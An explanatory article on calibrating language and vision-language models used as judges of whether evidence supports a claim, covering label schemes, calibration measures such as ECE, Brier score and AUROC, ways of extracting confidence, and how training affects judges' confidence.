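# Calibrating language and vision-language models as judges of whether evidence supports a claim

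## The judging task and what calibration means

A factuality benchmark measures how much of what a language model writes is supported by a body of evidence, such as a document, web page, photograph or video. People can do this checking, but they are slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. At that rate, the 6,500 texts they later scored by machine would have cost $26,000. Many benchmarks therefore use a second model as the judge (some papers say "verifier"). The judge receives a piece of evidence and a claim, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, meaning that it is enough to establish the claim without outside knowledge. When the evidence includes images or video, the judge is usually a vision-language model, which can take these as input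 along with text and answers in text.

The benchmark's published score is a count of the judge's verdicts, so it includes the judge's mistakes. Researchers try to deal with this by "calibrating" judges, but they use the word for three different things.

### From a passage to a verdict

Take an invented case. The evidence is a short passage:

> The Harrow Street library opened in 1931. In March 2019 the council closed it because of damp in the roof. It reopened in June 2021 with a new children's room.

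A model that has to summarise the passage writes:

> The Harrow Street library opened in 1931, closed in 2019 because of damp, and reopened in 2020 with a café.

When a sentence is only partly right, the usual remedy is to split it into subclaims, small statements that a judge can check one at a time.

| Subclaim | Three-way label | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|
| The Harrow Street library opened in 1931. | supported | supported |
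| The Harrow Street library closed in 2019. | supported | supported |
| The Harrow Street library closed because of damp. | supported | supported |
| The Harrow Street library reopened in 2020. | contradicted | not supported |
| The Harrow Street library reopened with a café. | not enough evidence | not supported |

Every subclaim repeats the library's name, because "it reopened in 2020" can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) drew claims from 14 fact-checking datasets and used a model to discard statements that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The filter removed about 42% of the examples.

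The case for splitting rests on how much a sentence holds. In the data of Min and colleagues, the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and about 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Their metric, also named FActScore, is the supported share of a text's subclaims. For a text $y$ with a list of subclaims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$,

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,],$$

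and a model's score is the average of $f$ over the prompts that it did not decline to answer. The library sentence gets 3/5, or 0.6.

Other rules score the same sentence differently. If every part of a sentence must have support, it gets 0. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, gives partial credit when scoring answers that cite documents. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) gives a sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, so the library sentence would get 0.5. Min and colleagues decided against a partial-support label because its definition can be subjective and can lead annotators to disagree. Their own metric assumes that support is not open to debate, that every subclaim deserves equal weight, and that the source does not contradict itself. It also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its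 score by writing less.

A judge also does not always do better when it checks a text in small pieces. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Its accuracy, with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally, was 73.0% when it checked claims one by one and 77.4% when it read each summary whole. The two runs used different prompts, so the wording may account for part of the gap.

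### Label schemes, and why support is not truth

The best-known three-way scheme comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), whose annotators marked 185,445 claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information either way. The difficult distinction is between evidence that contradicts a claim and evidence that doesn't settle it. Many readers would say that the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" refutes the claim that Shakira is Canadian. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to answer "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators should not use their own knowledge to judge the claim.

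Many later benchmarks merge the two failing labels. Seo and colleagues count a contradicted claim as "not attributable" to its document. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks the citations of research agents (models that search the web and write a report). It gives a claim 1 if the source supports it and 0 if the source contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. Merging the labels is fine for counting unsupported claims, but it hides the kind of error. The library's wrong reopening date and its invented café get the same label, though an editor would treat them differently.

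Support is also distinct from relevance. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, which cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. The source is on topic but contradicts the claim. A panel of six model judges disagreed more often about relevance than about factual support. Of the 378 decisions that were not unanimous, 263 concerned relevance and 115 concerned factual support. The disagreements about relevance were mostly in cases like the Taylor series example.

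In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a source supports a sentence by putting "According to" and the source in front of the sentence and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. A listener would agree that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph does not contain the number 25, so the test allows arithmetic and ordinary inference. The test does not measure whether the paragraph is correct, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

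Whether a subclaim is true is therefore a separate question from whether the passage supports it. If the real Harrow Street library has a café, the last subclaim is true but unsupported, and if the passage has the wrong opening year, the first subclaim is false but supported. Tamber and colleagues use FaithBench, a dataset of summaries that labels the first kind of case "Benign", meaning that general knowledge confirms the information but the article lacks it. The judge they built called 50 of the Benign summaries consistent with the article and 34 inconsistent. The original FaithBench evaluation grouped Benign summaries with the consistent ones, while Tamber and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

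### Where benchmarks use judges

Judges now do this work in three main settings. Factuality metrics such as FActScore split long answers into claims and report the share that are supported. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to evidence in images, audio and video. Citation checks test whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it; *Cited but Not Verified* runs such a check on 14 models over 130 research queries.

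Hallucination leaderboards rank models by how often they add material that the source does not support. Vectara has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles, then runs a detection model that scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that do, excluding articles the model declined to summarise. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which includes a test of answers about a supplied document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each pass or fail the whole response, and one ungrounded claim is enough to fail it. A further check fails answers that are too evasive to be useful, and the two judges' pass rates are then averaged. A long answer with one ungrounded claim therefore scores 0 on FACTS but could score above 0.9 on FActScore.

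### Three senses of calibration, and discrimination

A judge's confidence is the number it attaches to a verdict. The judge has **probability calibration** if, among the claims to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ is supported. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses calibration in this sense. A judge can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on some group of cases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It treats favouritism as miscalibration of this kind, where a judge is overconfident in answers from its own model family.

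**Human alignment** is the extent to which the judge draws the line between supported and unsupported claims where human annotators do. *Cited but Not Verified* uses "calibration" in this sense when it reports that its judge "was calibrated through manual review of 50–100 LLM judgments"; the judge gives binary verdicts, so there are no probabilities to calibrate. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses the word for a learned mapping from a judge's raw scores to the scores that people would give. A misaligned judge can be more lenient or stricter than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed on whether the cited sources gave full support for 69% of claims, and in 85% of the disagreements the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher had not. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than one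 annotator, flagging 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more severely.

**Score correction** adjusts a benchmark total for the judge's errors but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) base the adjustment on the judge's error rates, which they measure on a "calibration dataset", a sample that both people and the judge have labelled.

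Success in one sense of calibration does not guarantee success in another. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, studies judges that give graded ratings and draws a similar distinction between recovering the average human rating, the rating of each item, and the shape of the whole distribution. An average can be right while some individual ratings are too high and others too low.

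Discrimination is a fourth property, the ability to rank supported claims above unsupported ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with a tie counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, 50 corresponds to random ranking and 100 to perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would worsen a well-calibrated judge's probability calibration without changing its AUROC.

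### The measures and their blind spots

Two measures apply to confidences. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ claims into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin $B_k$, the mean confidence $\bar f_k$ with the supported share $\bar v_k$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar v_k-\bar f_k\bigr|.$$

Calibration error does not measure discrimination, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found a related problem when a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered trivia questions from memory. So many of its confidences were at the very top of the scale that any threshold loose enough to accept a useful share of the correct answers also accepted 24% of the wrong ones. They note that a judge with confidences bunched like this may still have an acceptable calibration error.

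The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence $f(c_i)$ and the outcome $v(c_i)$, which is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(v(c_i)-f(c_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Lower is better. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise it, and the single number does not reveal which of them is at fault.

The next three measures need only verdicts. A threshold, the confidence above which a claim counts as supported, turns confidences into verdicts, and every claim then falls into one of four groups: supported and accepted (TP), supported and rejected (FN), unsupported and rejected (TN), unsupported and accepted (FP). Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, TP/(TP+FN). Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, TN/(TN+FP). Balanced accuracy is their average:

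$$\text{Balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}.$$

Balanced accuracy doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 55% specificity scores 75%, and so does one with 55% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but the first accepts too many claims and the second rejects too many.

Macro F1 computes an F1 score for each class and averages the two:

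$$\text{Macro F1}=\frac12\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right).$$

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement between judge and annotator, $p_o$, with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of "supported" verdicts:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Macro F1 and kappa both change with the mix of claims in the sample, so neither measures the judge's quality alone. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. On a sample where half the claims are supported, its macro F1 is 0.90 and its kappa is 0.80. On a sample where 95% are supported, they fall to 0.71 and 0.43. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing judges because it does not change with the mix of claims.

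The choice matters on real data. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges for FACTS with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were grounded. The table shows results for three of the candidates, each with one prompt. Accuracy, macro F1 and sensitivity (published as recall) are taken from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from its precision and recall.

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
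|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.9 | 98.8 | 14.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.9 | 83.3 | 48.5 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 0.32 |

Plain accuracy ranks the three judges in the opposite order from balanced accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy because it accepted nearly everything and most of the sample was grounded, but it caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Macro F1, which Cheng and colleagues used to choose their judges, also penalizes this, but it rates the other two judges as level, while balanced accuracy puts GPT-5 four points ahead. The difference in specificity between those two amounts to 13 responses out of only 68, so their order is less certain than the scores make it look.

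Kendall's tau works one level up, on rankings. Benchmark designers take $n$ systems, rank them once by the judge's scores and once by human scores, and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($n_c$) and in opposite orders ($n_d$). Without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau runs from −1 to 1, and some papers multiply it by 100. It depends only on order, so a judge that adds 20 points to every system's score still gets a perfect tau. On the text reports that Martin and colleagues tested, their subclaim-level citation measure reached a tau of 79.2 with human judgements, against 66.3 for an older measure that works on whole sentences. This favours splitting sentences into subclaims, although the two measures also differ in other ways. Tau can also be computed over individual scores, as in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), where recalibrating the judges raised it from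 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers stuck to their sources but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 on whether summaries were complete.

### Ten claims at 0.9

For example, a judge might give each of ten claims a confidence of 0.9, while human annotators find that the evidence supports six of them. All ten claims fall into one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.9 and a supported share of 0.6, so the calibration gap is 0.3. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33.

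If every confidence is lowered to 0.6, the gap closes to zero and the Brier score falls to (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. The judge is then perfectly calibrated, in the probability sense, on these ten claims. But it still cannot distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. Every comparison between a supported and an unsupported claim is still a tie, so AUROC stays at 50.

The adjustment has not improved human alignment either. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts all ten claims before and after the adjustment, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%. A benchmark would report that 100% of the claims are supported, where the annotators found 60%. With a threshold of 0.7, the adjustment turns ten acceptances into ten rejections, and the benchmark would report 0%. Score correction can't recover the true share because, as Lee and colleagues observe of this extreme case,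 a judge that accepts everything produces the same total whatever the true share is.

A second judge gives 0.95 to the six supported claims and 0.85 to the other four. With ten equal bins, its calibration error is 0.37 and its Brier score is 0.29, both worse than the first judge's adjusted figures. Yet its AUROC is 100, and a threshold of 0.9 reproduces all ten human verdicts. The second judge would therefore be useful given a labelled sample large enough to locate that threshold. The first judge can't be fixed this way because it gives all ten claims the same confidence, so any rule that uses only confidence must give them all the same verdict.

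## How a verdict is turned into a confidence

A judge's verdict is a word such as "yes" or "no", and there are four common ways to attach a number to it. Token confidence is the probability the model assigned to that word. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated runs that end in the same verdict. Consistency measures whether the judge's answers and reasons still fit together when someone rewords or reverses the claim. Researchers who have the model's weights can also train probes on its hidden states or teach it dedicated confidence tokens. Different methods can give different numbers, and according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

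A confidence can also refer either to the claim or to the verdict. If a judge gives a claim a 10% chance of being supported and therefore rejects it, its confidence in the verdict is 90%. Most studies of judges' confidence use confidence in the verdict, so their probability calibration and AUROC depend on whether verdicts are right, not on whether claims are supported. This AUROC can differ greatly from the AUROC for claims. Suppose a judge gives every claim a support probability of either 0.999 or 0.001, and correctly judges 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones. Its AUROC for ranking supported claims above unsupported ones is 90. But its confidence in every verdict is 0.999, so its AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones is 50.

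### Answers from memory and answers from evidence

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence, token confidence and consistency on the same datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error of each on 187 scientific claims from SciFact and 190 claims from HoVER, whose claims each draw on several Wikipedia passages.

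| Model | SciFact, stated | SciFact, token | SciFact, consistency | HoVER, stated | HoVER, token | HoVER, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

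These errors are large, but the models made them while answering from memory, not while judging evidence. Although both datasets include evidence, the prompts contained only the claim and asked whether it was factual. Wang and colleagues wanted to know when a fact-checking system can skip the search for evidence.

Older work suggests that models are better calibrated when they are given the evidence. *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) tested the same models with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia, using token confidence throughout. On FEVER claims, GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.08 with the passages and 0.26 without them. For FLAN-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, the figures were 0.03 and 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 74% without the passages. The GPT-4o figures are therefore a poor guide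 to how GPT-4o would perform if given the abstract.

The comparison between methods is more useful. Across the three datasets of Wang and colleagues (the third is FELM-WK, a set of model-written claims), consistency had the lowest calibration error of the three signals in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Part of that advantage may come from consistency scores being lower overall, since any score lower than an inflated one will look better calibrated. A score that merged token confidence and consistency had lower calibration error than stated confidence in all 15 combinations. On SciFact with GPT-4o, however, the merged score was no better than stated confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones.

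### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. To get a confidence, the researcher looks at the step where the verdict appears, adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes" and of those that mean "no", and computes

$$p=\frac{\sum_{w\in Y} q(w)}{\sum_{w\in Y} q(w)+\sum_{w\in N} q(w)},$$

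where $q(w)$ is the probability of token $w$, and $Y$ and $N$ are the two sets. Guan and colleagues included "Yes", "yes" and "YES" in the first set, along with the letter that stood for that answer. If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.72, the "no" tokens 0.18 and everything else 0.10, then $p$ is 0.8. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same formula and describes the bare verdict as a one-bit version of $p$, which loses most of the information needed to rank claims.

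The method needs a single call and no extra text, but the provider has to return the token probabilities. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's interface for Claude did not return them, and OpenAI's reasoning models did so only with reasoning switched off. Wang, Khalid and colleagues could get them for Gemini only through Google's Vertex AI service. A provider may also return only the 20 most likely tokens. If no form of "no" is among them, the formula gives a confidence of exactly 1.

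Even when the probabilities are available, they may hardly vary. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a claim and its evidence, and asked for an analysis and a verdict in JSON. The probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. It was close to useless for telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 52 on FEVER, 51 on SciFact and 37 on SummEval, a set of news summaries. On three open Qwen3.5 models the AUROC was between 32 and 49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini's token confidence did better on data from Indeed, the jobs site where the researchers work, with an AUROC of 72 on whether claims about a job seeker matched the résumé.

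A written rationale is one likely reason for the extreme values. Let $x$ be the claim with its evidence and $r$ a rationale that the judge might write. Before it writes anything, its overall probability of reaching "yes" is an average over all the rationales it could produce:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{yes}\mid x,r).$$

A token read after the rationale gives only $P(\text{yes}\mid x,r)$, the probability of "yes" given the one rationale the judge wrote. Suppose a judge is checking the claim that the Harrow Street library, which closed in March 2019 and reopened in June 2021, was shut for more than two years. In 70% of its rationales it counts the months correctly and then puts 0.99 on "yes", and in the other 30% it miscounts and puts 0.01 on "yes". The average over rationales is about 0.70, but the judge is nearly certain in every run.

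Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), using datasets of human preferences between answers. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale, a rationale cut the average standard deviation of its score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 (with the scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1). With the mean of the distribution as the score, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked the preferred answer 79.3% of the time without a rationale and 72.7% with one. But when Llama had to choose directly between two answers, dropping the rationale lowered its accuracy from 74.2% to 68.6%.

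### A confidence in words or digits

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text and adds only a few tokens to the output. The model often writes a rationale before giving the number. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the judge reads a passage, a question and an answer, writes a reason of up to 300 characters, and then gives a probability that depends on that reason.

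The main weakness is that models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right in 85% of those cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest overall calibration error of the six, at 0.08, compared with 0.15 for Gemini. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

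Changing the scale on which models state their confidence helps a little. Dai and Wang computed a ratio that equals 1 when a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as its accuracy would allow. A scale of 0 to 20 gave a better ratio than 0 to 100 for every model, but GPT-5.2 improved only from 0.92 to 0.95. Models' stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale even when the bottom was raised to 60.

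Whether stated confidence is too high depends on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The average stated confidence was 88% and the average accuracy 79%. On easier tests, such as reading questions about a supplied passage, most models were underconfident. One test, HaluEval, is close to a support judgement because the model sees a short passage, a question and a ready-made answer, and rates the chance that the answer is correct. About half of the answers were false, and the models' ratings were too high on average. Overconfidence on this test therefore means being too ready to believe the answer, the kind of error that would raise a benchmark score.

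Sometimes a model's answer contains no usable confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), rewording the prompt left Mistral-7B-Instruct with a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its answers on one dataset. A benchmark that silently drops answers without one would report calibration only for the few that remain.

### Repeated samples

For sampled confidence, the researcher runs the judge $n$ times with some randomness and records how often the most common verdict appears. This doesn't require token probabilities, but it takes $n$ times as many calls, so a benchmark with 10,000 subclaims needs 100,000 calls at ten samples each. The verdict must also be able to vary between runs. Qi and colleagues counted this method as unavailable for GPT-5.4-mini because OpenAI did not let users set the temperature (the amount of randomness) while reasoning was on.

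Ten samples give a coarse estimate of how likely a judge is to answer "yes" to a claim. If the chance is 70%, the standard error of the share of "yes" answers is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}$, or about 14 points. If the chance is 90%, all ten runs will answer "yes" 35% of the time, giving a recorded confidence of 1.

Samples are most informative when each run writes its own rationale first, since the share of "yes" then estimates the average in the formula above. If the verdict comes first, sampling only approximates the token probability and takes more compute. The temperature also distorts this estimate. At a setting of 0.7, a judge whose probability of "yes" is 0.8 will answer "yes" about 88% of the time. Agreement between samples doesn't guarantee a good signal. Qi and colleagues tested CoT-UQ, a method that samples five chains of reasoning per claim, on evidence-based verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini.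 Its AUROC was 65 on SummEval and 58 on FEVER, better than the token probability but still modest.

### Reworded, negated and opposing versions

A judge that understands a claim should give the same verdict when the claim is reworded without changing its meaning. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary training does not enforce this, because it scores each output separately instead of comparing answers to related questions. They also want models to reject any statement that contradicts one they have accepted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 2 70B failed to do so, answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

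The negation test has to be changed for judging support, because evidence may support neither a claim nor its negation. The Harrow Street passage does not mention a café, so a good judge should reject both "the library reopened with a café" and "the library reopened without a café". Accepting both would be a clear error, since they cannot both be true, but a score that requires the two support probabilities to add up to 1 would also penalise a judge for rejecting both, even when that is correct.

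Wang, Khalid and colleagues compared a model's explanations instead of its verdicts. They prompted the model for $K$ explanations assuming the claim was true and $K$ assuming it was false. A second, smaller model then estimated how strongly each explanation in one set contradicted each in the other, in both directions, and the consistency score was 1 minus the average. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the correct answer should mention Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations agree. The method needs only text output, but it requires $2K$ explanations and $2K^2$ comparisons per claim. The score measures agreement, not the probability of being right, so a low calibration error depends partly on where the scores happen to fall. A model can also make the same mistake in every explanation and still get a high score.

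Qi and colleagues' method needs no extra calls to the judge. It looks for contradictions within a single written analysis, such as a "no" verdict when most of the steps find support. It combines this with other features of the text, such as hedging words and whether quotations appear in the source, using weights fitted to labelled verdicts. The AUROC was 74 on FEVER, 72 on SummEval and 91 on SciFact with GPT-4.1-mini, and 66, 76 and 80 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The judge had the evidence in all these tests. The method misses errors where the reasoning is coherent but mistaken. In 59% of the wrong FEVER verdicts, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict.

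### Overconfident judges and the TH-Score

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared stated, sampled and token confidence on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The judge picks the better one, as in a preference judgement, but the standard is correctness, and the judge gets no evidence to check against. Accuracy in the table is from the runs with stated confidence, and the other columns are calibration errors.

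| Judge | Accuracy | Stated | Sampled (10 runs) | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

For the three GPT models, the calibration errors from token probabilities are close to the share of wrong verdicts, as happens when confidence is almost always near 1. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so sampling could add little, and its errors are similar. Stated confidence was better calibrated, perhaps only because the models usually state lower numbers. Most of GPT-4.1's ratings were above 85, but few were above 95. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was more accurate and better calibrated.

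Tian and colleagues also proposed the TH-Score, for people who want to accept confident verdicts automatically. It looks only at verdicts with a confidence above 90% or below 10% in the main experiments. If $a$ is the accuracy of those verdicts and $s$ is their percentage of all verdicts, then

$$\text{TH}=(e^{\,a-0.5}-1)\times s.$$

A judge scores well if many of its verdicts have extreme confidence and most of those are right. For GPT-4.1, 38% of verdicts had extreme confidence, and 83.5% of these were right. The formula gives GPT-4.1 a score of 15.1, but the published score is 7.55, and the paper's other scores are also about half of what the formula gives. This discrepancy doesn't change the ranking of judges.

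The TH-Score is a poor measure of calibration because it never compares confidence with accuracy. By its formula, a judge that is right 80% of the time would score 35 if it always stated 95% confidence, but 0 if it always stated 80%, which would be perfect calibration. The score also rises when verdicts with a confidence below 10% turn out to be right, although a calibrated judge should nearly always be wrong there. It is better read as a measure of how much work a judge could take over from people, assuming they trust its extreme confidence values.

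### Token or stated confidence

Studies differ on whether stated confidence or token confidence is better calibrated. Stated confidence had the lower error for the GPT models on JudgeBench. In the memory-based tests of Wang, Khalid and colleagues, token confidence was better in 8 of 15 cases. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token confidence, and even further above accuracy.

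Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. After a bare question, the average token confidence was 0.15 and its AUROC was 57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the figures were 0.73 and 76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 70, between the two. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the preceding text changed which method had the lower calibration error.

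Kim and Kang scored whole answers, and the effect may be smaller for a single "yes" or "no". Their rule that stated and token confidence must describe the same answer still applies to judges. Wang, Khalid and colleagues got the two numbers from different prompts, one of which asked for written reasoning, so the numbers may sometimes describe different verdicts.

### What training does to confidence

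A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models before and after this further training, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. For Gemma 3 27B, the two changes together raised calibration error from 0.10 to 0.25.

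In an experiment closer to judging, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked for its confidence in that answer. They put the answer either in the user's message or in an earlier reply from the model. The model's stated confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be its own, and the probability of the word "true" was 16 points higher. A judge usually reads the claim in the user's message, which should avoid this bias. The bias could return if the prompt asks how sure the judge is of the verdict it has just given, though they did not test that.

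Two explanations have been proposed for why preference training, in which people's choices between answers guide the model, makes models overconfident. Reward models, which stand in for those people during training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. Training towards the preferred answer may also lower the probability of reasonable alternatives, which leaves the remaining answer with too much probability.

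Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers creates a different problem when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that ordinary training with this kind of reward harmed calibration, and that adding a reward for calibrated confidence improved it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports that, for three small models including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones.

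Evidence on whether reasoning models are well calibrated is mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained by reinforcement learning stated their confidence poorly, and their token probabilities were usually a more accurate measure of it. But Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, and the average calibration error was 0.04 for five reasoning models and 0.15 for six chat models. Reasoning models are good at working out probabilities, which helps with that task. Deciding whether a passage supports a claim involves no such calculation, so the result may not carry over.

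## Why judges err on written evidence

Even when judges have the evidence in front of them, they tend to accept unsupported claims more often than they reject supported ones. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three smaller models from the MiniCheck series on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. On average, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 34% of the unsupported claims but rejected only 12% of the supported ones. Three of the other judges also leaned towards acceptance, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa leaned slightly towards rejection.

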